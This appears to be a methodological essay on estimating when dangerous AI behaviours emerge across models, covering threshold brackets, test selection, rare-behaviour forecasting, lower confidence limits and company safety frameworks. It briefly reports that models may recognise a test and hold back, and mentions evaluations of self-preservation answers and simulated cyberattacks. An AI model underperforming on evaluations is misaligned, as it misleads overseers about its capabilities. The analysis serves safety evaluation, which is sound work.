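A steeper curve always fits better, so there is no finite best slope. Statisticians call this separation. Software typically stops at some very large slope and reports an even larger standard error.

A version of this problem arises when only the strongest model shows a behaviour, say in 6 of 50 runs. The steeper the curve, the closer it can come to 0% for all the other models while still matching that model's 12%. This pattern is probably common for dangerous behaviours, because developers look hardest for such behaviours when they are new.

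A penalty on large slopes makes the estimate finite, but the steepness of the curve then depends heavily on the penalty. It is more honest to report a bracket. In the first example, the ability appears somewhere between 140 and 145, and the results give no information about where in that range.

In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) report thresholds for how far a problem must exceed a physical limit before a model rejects it. They asked 12 models to solve engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks, and made some of the problems impossible by setting the load or speed slightly above the limit. The horizontal axis is the size of the violation, which the researchers can set exactly.

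Yang and Wang tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on six impossible beams at each of several violation sizes. The model rejected none of the six at 0.03% and all six at 0.1%. The upper end of their bracket is the smallest violation size for which the model rejects at least half the problems at that size and at every larger size tested. The lower end is the next smaller size tested, so the bracket here is 0.03% to 0.1%. They describe the bracket as a summary of the counts, not a confidence interval.

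Even six beams per level provide fairly good evidence in such a clear case. If the true rejection rate at 0.03% were 50%, the chance of no rejections in six would be under 2%. The evidence for Claude Haiku 5.5's bracket of 1% to 3% is much weaker, because the model rejected two of four beams at each level from 3% upward, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 85%.

Three other models rejected nearly every impossible problem down to the smallest violation tested, 0.01%. Their thresholds are at or below that level, so Yang and Wang call them bounded rather than measured. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted all 20 impossible beams in the main set. It may ignore such violations altogether, or it may start to reject them only at or beyond 30%, the largest violation tested. Yang and Wang label a parameter "not estimable" when, as here, very different values fit the results about equally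 well. An evaluator who finds no events in any model has the same problem, because the threshold may lie just above the strongest model's capability.

Fable's bracket also depends on which beams are tested. In the main set, which used different designs and more coarsely rounded numbers, Fable rejected only four of eight beams with violations of 0.3% or 1%, even though both sizes are well above the bracket. A sharp step in one set of problems is therefore weak evidence of a general threshold.

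### Can three models locate a capability floor?

*Is Capability a Liability?* claims a threshold on Epoch's capabilities index. Its forecasting tasks required models to give five percentiles in a fixed format, and the analysis included a model on a task only if at least 80% of its answers were readable. The researchers tried to extend the study to weaker models by adding three small ones, but these often described how they would make the forecast instead of giving one. The researchers interpret this as a capability floor at an index of about 115, below which many prompts yield no usable answer.

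The table shows the share of readable answers on three of the six tasks for the new models and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model already in the study.

| Model | Index | Simulated epidemics | COVID-19 | Hyperinflation | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 112 | 66% | not run | not run | 0 of 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | about 113 | 82% | 97% | 42% | 3 of 6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 114 | at least 80% | at least 80% | at least 80% | all |
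| Llama 3.1 8B | 116 | 69% | 52% | 75% | 0 of 6 |

A floor at 115 would have a model below it that passed everything and a model above it that failed everything, the opposite of what a floor should show. There is also a gap of 12 index points between Llama 3.1 8B and the next model in the study, which is at 128.

The order of the four models is uncertain. Qwen's position is an estimate because Epoch's published list doesn't include that model, and the original GPT-4's 90% interval on the index was more than nine points wide. Some of the failures are also narrow. Llama gave 9 readable answers out of 12 on hyperinflation, which is compatible with a true rate between 47% and 91%.

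Even a perfect ordering of three models would be weak evidence that capability affects the result, because three models would line up in the expected order by chance one time in six. The paper notes elsewhere that an exact two-sided test on *N* models can't give a *p*-value below 2/*N*!. This minimum is 0.017 for five models and 0.083 for four, so no ordering of four models can be significant at the 5% level.

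I think the three models show only that some small models with index values around 112 to 116 can't reliably do this task in the required format. They don't locate a floor. The researchers had also excluded three other models because too few of their forecasts were readable, or none were in a trial batch. Plotting those models against the index would have doubled the number of failures. The floor is a side remark in an appendix, and the paper's main results don't depend on it.

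### Choosing which models to test

If testing is expensive, an evaluator can choose the most informative models to test. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, developed a method for choosing them using thousands of open models. They estimate a "capability boundary", the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of training compute, and assume that it follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute.

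The uncertainty of such a curve depends on where the tested models lie, and the evaluator can calculate it before running any test. A model at a compute level where the curve has already levelled off helps to determine the ceiling but provides almost no information about where the rise begins. The method divides the compute axis into bins and looks for the set of models that maximizes

−(average variance of the curve across bins) + λ × Σ log(number of models in bin + ε)

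while keeping the total cost within a budget. The second term rewards an even spread. A second model in a bin adds about 0.69 to the sum, whereas an eleventh adds only 0.10. The constant λ sets how much the spread matters, and ε is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite for empty bins. Zhang and colleagues assume that the cost of testing a model is proportional to its parameter count, and add whichever model brings the largest gain for its cost until the budget runs out.

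The method was tested by fitting curves to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. About 20% of the full budget gave curves nearly as good as those from all the models. On two of the six benchmarks, 5% was enough.

These savings depend on having many more models than are needed to fit the curve. With eight models, 20% of the budget would cover one or two. The method also requires an initial guess of the curve, so an evaluator with no idea where a behaviour begins can't calculate which models would be most informative. Zhang and colleagues warn that the boundary reflects only the models they observed, so a new training method could push scores above it.

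### Borrowing information from other tests

When data are scarce, each estimate can also use information from the others. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) presents a two-stage method for doing this in evaluations that report a separate score for each type of task.

The first stage uses an easily obtained prediction of each result, such as a grade from another language model. The evaluator has this prediction for every item but a reliable grade for only a sample. The estimate for a task type is the average prediction over all its items, corrected for the predictions' average error in the sample. If the automatic grader finds misbehaviour in 12% of all runs but overstates the rate by 3 percentage points in the checked sample, the corrected estimate is 9%. The full method also adjusts how much weight the predictions get.

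The second stage pulls each task type's estimate toward a regression fitted to all of them. The weight on a task type's own estimate is

γ = σ²/(σ² + *d*)

where σ² is the variance of the true rates around the regression and *d* is the sampling variance of the estimate. An evaluator could apply the same formula to AI models instead of task types. With the earlier scatter of 5 points and a rate of 10%, a model with 50 runs would get a weight of 0.58 on its own rate and 0.42 on the fitted curve. With 500 runs, its own rate would get 0.93.

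The method gave more accurate estimates than using each group's data alone, both on a benchmark and on conversations with real users, and its 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. But it assumes that the errors are normally distributed and that *d* is known, and these assumptions are weakest where data are scarce. The invented model at 125 had no events, so if the evaluator estimated *d* from the raw rate, *d* would be zero and the formula would treat the model's rate of 0% as exact. A badly chosen regression can also make the estimates worse, and a smooth one will blur a sudden onset, as a GAM does.

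The method also requires a probability sample, in which every item has a known chance of selection. Kawano and colleagues tested what happens without one by making responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to enter a sample from a dataset of user ratings. As the sample grew, the bias stayed roughly the same but the intervals narrowed, so they contained the true value less often. Safety evaluators often pick scenarios because they expect trouble, or review transcripts because someone flagged them, and collecting more data this way would make them more confident in the wrong rate.

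### Extrapolating to rare behaviours

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* addresses behaviours too rare to appear in an ordinary test. A deployed model may process billions of queries a day, so a behaviour that never appears in a few thousand test queries can still occur in use.

The method estimates the probability that the model responds harmfully to each test query, sometimes by sampling many responses to the same query. It then measures how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. The researchers found that the logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of queries, and they extrapolate that pattern to untested numbers of queries.

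One test, on dangerous information such as instructions for making harmful chemicals, extrapolated from small samples of queries to much larger numbers, for example from 900 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. In another test, models answered multiple-choice questions in which some answers showed power-seeking or self-preservation. The average error in the predicted probability for the worst query was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method.

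A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can help decide whether a risk needs attention, but it is too imprecise to locate a threshold. If the forecast is 1%, the true value could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The forecast also assumes that the power law continues beyond the tested range and that real users send the same kinds of queries as the test. If users discover a new way to bypass a model's safeguards, the test queries won't include it.

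Anthropic's method extrapolates to more queries for the same model, not to a stronger model, but it could still help with estimating thresholds. An evaluator could use it to estimate a worst-case risk for each of the weaker models and check whether that risk rises before the first event appears. This requires a probability for each query, which a count of 0 events in 50 runs doesn't provide.

### Where to test next

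The table uses the invented dataset with the gap to compare how much different choices of the next model would help. It starts from the six models left after removing those at 140 and 145. The model at 160 is new, and its rate of 46% is the broken line's prediction.

| Model added (invented data) | 95% interval for the breakpoint | 10% crossing by three methods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 129 to 146 | 140.0 to 145.0 |
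| 160 | 137 to 144 | 140.0 to 145.0 |
| 145 | 132 to 142 | 141.0 to 143.3 |
| 140 | 138 to 145 | 143.9 to 145.0 |
| 140 and 145 | 138 to 142 | 143.3 to 143.7 |

The intervals assume equal noise, and the three methods are the same as in the first table. A model at 160 narrows the breakpoint interval about as much as one at 140, because it fixes the slope of the right-hand line, which then determines where that line meets the baseline. This only works if the rise is straight from the breakpoint to 160. If the rate accelerates or levels off on the way, the interval will be narrow but in the wrong place. The model at 160 adds little information about the gap itself, where the three methods disagree as much as they did without it (last column).

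The model at 140 still behaves like the baseline, which rules out an early breakpoint, and the model at 145 already misbehaves more often, which rules out a late one. Evaluators should therefore try to test models close to the suspected breakpoint on both sides.

It is best to test models in stages. A first round with widely spaced models shows roughly where the rate changes, and each later test can use a model near the middle of the remaining gap. Two more models shrink a gap of 15 index points to about 4, if each has enough runs to show which side of the threshold it is on. Yang and Wang similarly added finer steps after a pilot and a dense grid to resolve Fable's transition.

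Evaluators can't obtain an AI model with an index of exactly 142 on demand. They may have to use an older model, a smaller member of the same family or a saved checkpoint, each of which can introduce the confounders discussed earlier. If no suitable model falls in the gap, the next best use of the budget is probably to run new scenarios on the two models on either side of it.

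## Do these estimates err on the side of caution?

These estimates mostly don't err on the side of caution unless the evaluator deliberately makes them cautious. The word "conservative" can also cause confusion here. To a statistician it means requiring strong evidence before declaring that a behaviour has become more common, which places the threshold late, whereas to a safety engineer it means raising the alarm before the danger arrives, which places the threshold early.

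In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose common thresholds for AI companies and use "conservative" in both senses. They call their estimate of the harm from AI-assisted hacking conservative because it ignores the use of AI for defence and so makes the harm look larger. They also call their threshold for automated AI research conservative because it registers only progress that has already happened, but this means companies will cross it late. Below, "conservative" and "cautious" always have the safety engineer's meaning.

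### Which way each error pushes

| Source of error | Effect on the estimated threshold | Size in the invented examples |
|---|---|---|
| Missed rare events | Too late | 50 runs have a 60% chance of missing a 1% behaviour |
| Weak elicitation | Too late | Unknown, because the runs can't reveal it |
| Using a tree's first cut as the onset | Too late | 147.5, against a breakpoint of 140 |
| Waiting for a statistically significant rise | Too late | With a fifth of the runs, no onset at all |
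| Averaging over developers | Too late for the worst developer | Up to 5 points if its models have twice the odds of misbehaving |
| One bend fitted to an accelerating rise | Too late | 138 instead of 130 |
| Smoothing across a sharp start | Too early | 5% crossing at 139.0 instead of 141.3 |
| One bend fitted to a rise that levels off | Too early | 126.6 instead of 130 |
| Confounding | Either | Can create a threshold where there is none |

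Most of these errors delay the warning, including missed events and weak elicitation, which are the hardest to detect because they affect the data before anyone fits a curve. Averaging over developers is a problem because the first dangerous model is unlikely to come from an average developer.

The data for the same eight invented models gave values of 139 (where the smoothed rates cross 5%), 140 (the breakpoint) and 147.5 (the tree's first cut). These values measure different things, but an evaluator could report any of them as "the threshold". By 147.5, the rate is already about 18%.

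Smoothing can make the estimated crossing later, as it does just before a plateau, so having the earliest estimate is a poor reason to prefer the smoothed curve. It is better to use the most accurate fit available and then subtract a margin whose size the evaluator can explain.

### From index points to months

A margin in index points is hard to judge, but a developer can plan around months. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. At that rate, the 8.5 points between the smoothed curve's answer and the tree's are worth almost seven months. The intervals for the breakpoint convert as follows:

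| Data and noise assumption (invented data) | 95% interval | Width in points | Width in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models, equal noise | 137.7 to 142.0 | 4.3 | 3½ |
| All eight models, binomial noise | 136 to 144 | 8 | 6½ |
| Without 140 and 145, equal noise | 129 to 146 | 17 | 14 |
| Without 140 and 145, binomial noise | 125 to 148 | 23 | 18 |

The evaluator can date the onset to within about half a year using all eight models, but the gap in the data makes the uncertainty longer than the time between most developers' releases.

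The conversion assumes that capability rises smoothly, but an individual developer's models improve in jumps. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic's own version of the index puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 145, Claude Opus 4.6 at 152 and Claude Mythos Preview at 161. All three came out within four and a half months. With steps of seven or nine points, a developer could go from a model below the interval of 137.7 to 142.0 to one above it, without having a model inside it to test.

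### Making an estimate cautious on purpose

The simplest cautious estimate is a one-sided lower confidence limit. If the experiment were repeated many times, a 95% lower limit would fall below the true threshold in 95% of the repeats. The lower end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval would fall below it in 97.5% of them, so it is slightly more cautious than necessary.

The 95% lower limit for the invented breakpoint is 138.2 with equal noise and about 137 with binomial noise. When the broken line is fitted in log-odds, the breakpoint has no lower limit within the data, so the 10% crossing is again easier to work with. With a straight line in log-odds, the estimated 10% crossing is 143.5 and its lower limit is 140.4.

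Using a lower limit as the threshold also gives developers a reason to test more. If the evaluator removes the models at 140 and 145, the lower end of the binomial interval for the breakpoint falls from 136 to 125, so a developer with less data has to act earlier. A rule that sets the threshold only once there is a significant rise has the opposite effect, because the developer who tests least gets the latest threshold.

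The lower limit covers only uncertainty about where the threshold is. A developer also needs a margin for progress between tests. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers that trail the leading companies, calls for a full capability evaluation at least every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated. At 15 points a year, models gain 7.5 points in six months, which lowers the invented line from 140.4 to 132.9. If the safeguards take another two months to build, the developer should start building them at about 130.

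A margin based on the average pace can run out quickly when progress speeds up. Anterola and colleagues calculate that Anthropic's scores rose by 43.6 points a year from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview. At that rate, the 7.5-point margin would last two months instead of six. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company test more often or change its alert thresholds if progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that the company doesn't explain what the buffer is.

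The choice of a 95% limit is a convention, and an evaluator can replace it with a judgement about costs. Let *p* be the probability that a model has passed the threshold, *L* the cost of a late alarm and *F* the cost of a false one. Acting is worthwhile if the expected cost of doing nothing, *pL*, exceeds the expected cost of acting needlessly, (1 − *p*)*F*. This is the case when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *L*)

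If a late alarm is nine times as bad as a false one, the developer should act once the probability reaches 10%. The table applies this rule to the 10% crossing and, as a simplification, treats confidence limits as probabilities.

| Cost of a late alarm relative to a false one | Act when the probability exceeds | Index at which to act (invented data) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 143.5 |
| 4 | 20% | 142.1 |
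| 9 | 10% | 141.2 |
| 19 | 5% | 140.4 |
| 99 | 1% | 138.6 |

Someone who thinks a late alarm is 99 times as bad as an early one would act only five points earlier than someone who thinks they are equally bad. People with very different attitudes to risk could therefore agree fairly closely on where to act, provided they trust the fitted curve.

### What a lower limit leaves out

The lower limit is valid only if the statistical model is right. In the earlier example of an accelerating rise, even the lower end of the breakpoint's interval was above the true onset, so a limit set there would still have been too late.

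The lower limit also can't account for better elicitation. Better prompts or tools that doubled the odds of the behaviour would lower the 10% crossing by 5.2 points, more than the 3.1 points between the estimate and its lower limit. Changes of that size are plausible. Anterola and colleagues cite tests in which models got up to 59% further through a simulated cyberattack with 100 million tokens than with 10 million, with no sign of a plateau. A threshold estimated at the smaller budget would be too high for anyone using the larger one.

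*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that improvements made after the main training run can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. If a threshold is estimated in training compute, a tenfold margin might therefore cover these improvements or be only half as large as needed.

Models that recognise a test may also hold back. In a series of Anthropic's trials on biological weapons, Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful to experts than its predecessor. Anterola and colleagues caution that the apparent decline could be noise or the result of the model recognising the trial. If stronger models hold back more, the fitted curve will be too flat, and every threshold read from it, including the lower limit, will be too late.

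An evaluator can add a further margin for these problems, but must set its size using experiments on elicitation or judgement. Reporting it separately from the statistical margin lets others see which part is based on data.

### Lines that wait for evidence

Several AI companies have published policy thresholds, but Anterola and colleagues describe them as ad hoc and poorly justified. They instead propose minimum thresholds, or floors, that every company could accept and an outsider could check.

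Their lowest floor for hacking uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model reaches the floor when its rate of completing the whole attack within a budget of 100 million tokens is distinguishable from zero. To prevent a single noisy result from being decisive, they require the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, an exact confidence limit for a rate, to be above zero. But any single success puts the bound above zero, and one success in ten runs gives 0.25%. The rule therefore requires only one success, which is the more cautious reading but doesn't protect against noise as they intended.

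Ten runs are also too few to make the floor reliable. A model that has a 5% chance of completing the attack on each run would fail all ten runs 60% of the time. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6's completion rate as below 5% because it completed none of its ten runs, but that result alone is compatible with a rate of up to 26%.

The average number of completed steps gave an earlier warning:

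| Model | Release | Average steps completed (of 32) | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

An alarm set at 16 steps would have gone off about two months before the first full completion, although 16 is easy to choose in hindsight. Anterola and colleagues prefer the boundary at zero partly because they would have to defend any specific rate, such as 5%. They designed their floor to be hard to dispute, and a floor like that will often give a late warning.

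The same is true of their floor for automated AI research, which a company reaches when AI speeds up progress to at least five times the past trend for at least three months. They based it on the companies' wording. OpenAI's framework refers to a fivefold speed-up lasting several months, which they take to mean three, and Anthropic's refers to a doubling, which they take to last a year. Each adds one extra year of progress, since (5 − 1) × 3 months and (2 − 1) × 12 months both equal 12 months. They chose the fivefold speed-up because it requires more advanced capabilities, so all the companies should be able to accept it.

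Given the baseline of 16.4 index points a year, a company would gain about 20 points in the three months before it reached this floor, more than half the distance between the weakest and strongest invented models. Claude Mythos Preview's rate of progress was 2.7 times the baseline, which is below the floor. By the safety engineer's standard, a floor like this can confirm that something has gone wrong but is a poor early warning.

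### Lines set low on purpose

Under METR's template, a model counts as safe to develop and deploy with respect to catastrophic risk only if it scores below a threshold on every listed benchmark and has no special training on biological data. METR describes the thresholds as set "conservatively to err on the side of safety", well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024. The template leaves the values blank for each developer to fill in.

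Developers following the template would also publish two kinds of benchmark score for each dangerous capability. An early warning threshold is a score below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the capability. A hazardous capability indicator is the developer's best estimate of the score a model would have if it did have the capability. These correspond roughly to the lower limit and the point estimate of a fitted threshold, and publishing both would let outsiders see the margin between them.

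In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. They suggest setting some thresholds about halfway to human expert level, especially for models whose weights anyone will be able to download. For studies of uplift, meaning how much an AI model improves people's performance at a dangerous task, they suggest that developers might check whether the upper end of the confidence interval is below the threshold. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they recommend collecting a larger sample.

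Anthropic had set a threshold of twofold uplift for its trials on biological weapons, and Claude Opus 4.5's point estimate was just below it, at 1.97. Anterola and colleagues note that the samples were small and that Anthropic reported no confidence intervals. The upper end of an interval would have crossed the threshold if it were only 2% above the estimate, so a developer who used the upper end would almost certainly have treated the model as over the threshold.

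For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues sketch a future floor with a similar margin. A company would simulate many scenarios from experts' estimates of uplift and compare the 90th percentile result with a threshold, such as a twofold increase. A model would reach the floor once 10% of the simulations exceeded the threshold, which is the right cutoff if a late alarm is nine times as bad as a false one. Companies can't use this floor yet because nobody has collected the necessary estimates.

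### Acting when danger can't be ruled out

Companies have sometimes acted as if a model had crossed a threshold without being sure that it had. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed a threshold on chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI later treated GPT-5 as having "High" biological capability, while saying it lacked definitive evidence.

Such decisions are cautious, but the size of their margins isn't stated. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its lighter safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. In its account of the 2026 revision, Anthropic (2026) admits that models had clearly approached some thresholds but that it often couldn't tell whether they had passed them. Because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue that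 the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies produced results.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, limits some of this discretion. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers can decide how much risk is acceptable, but they must define measurable, capability-based risk tiers in advance. This prevents them from loosening a threshold when a model is about to cross it.

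### Compute as a first filter

Compute thresholds are the easiest to apply before a model exists. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. A US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, required companies to report models above 10²⁶.

Heim and Koessler recommend using compute thresholds only to decide which models to examine more closely, and basing most decisions about safeguards on capability tests. They estimate that the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, the EU's threshold, which is a tenth of the American one, applies to the largest models about 20 months earlier than the American one would have.

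A drawback of the lower threshold is that it also covers more harmless models. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) notes that all frontier models were above 10²⁵ FLOP by July 2025. The EU threshold could therefore still separate the leading models from smaller ones, but not the more dangerous leading models from the rest.

### Does any of these lines rest on a fitted threshold?

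None of the thresholds described here was set by fitting a breakpoint, smooth curve or forest to the rate of a behaviour across models. Anterola and colleagues' floor for AI research compares new models with a trend in capability over time, but their worked example calculates that trend from only two models. They took the factor of five from OpenAI's wording. Under METR's template, developers forecast how much compute a model would need to exceed the template's thresholds, so the fitted curve predicts when a model will reach a threshold but isn't used to set it.

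Fitted curves have a similar use under the EU code. Developers who sign it have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions. They could naturally base this forecast on a level crossing and an interval that accurately reflects its uncertainty, both converted into months.

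Experts haven't agreed on a better way to set thresholds either. Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in late 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). Participants generally agreed that thresholds should be justified and account for uncertainty, and that training compute alone shouldn't determine whether a risk is unacceptable, but they reached no consensus on how to justify any specific threshold.

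### The case against wide margins

A margin wide enough to cover every possible error can have serious drawbacks. In the invented example, the developer would start building safeguards at an index of about 130, more than ten months before the best estimate of when its models reach a 10% rate. If those safeguards slow the model down or block legitimate users, the developer will have those problems for most of a year, perhaps for no benefit.

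Low lines can also catch models that few people would consider dangerous. METR's template lists two biology benchmarks on which human experts score 79% and 38.4%. Lines set at half those scores would be 39.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored 57.4% and 20%, so it would have crossed both. False alarms become more likely if crossing the line on any one of several benchmarks is enough to trigger a response. With ten independent benchmarks and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%.

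Repeated false alarms make the next warning less credible. Anthropic hoped that reaching a capability threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. It found that precautionary safeguards were workable within the company, but that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for outsiders to act. A government is unlikely to restrict a whole industry because one company can't rule out a danger.

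It is probably best to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Heim and Koessler recommend attaching light, less definitive requirements to crude measures such as compute, and letting developers drop precautionary safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. In METR's template, crossing one of the low benchmark lines leads first to more thorough testing. The developer of the invented models could test more often and start preparing safeguards from 130, and put them into use at 140.4, the lower limit for the 10% crossing. A false alarm at 130 would lead to some extra test runs and preparation, but no user would lose access to anything.
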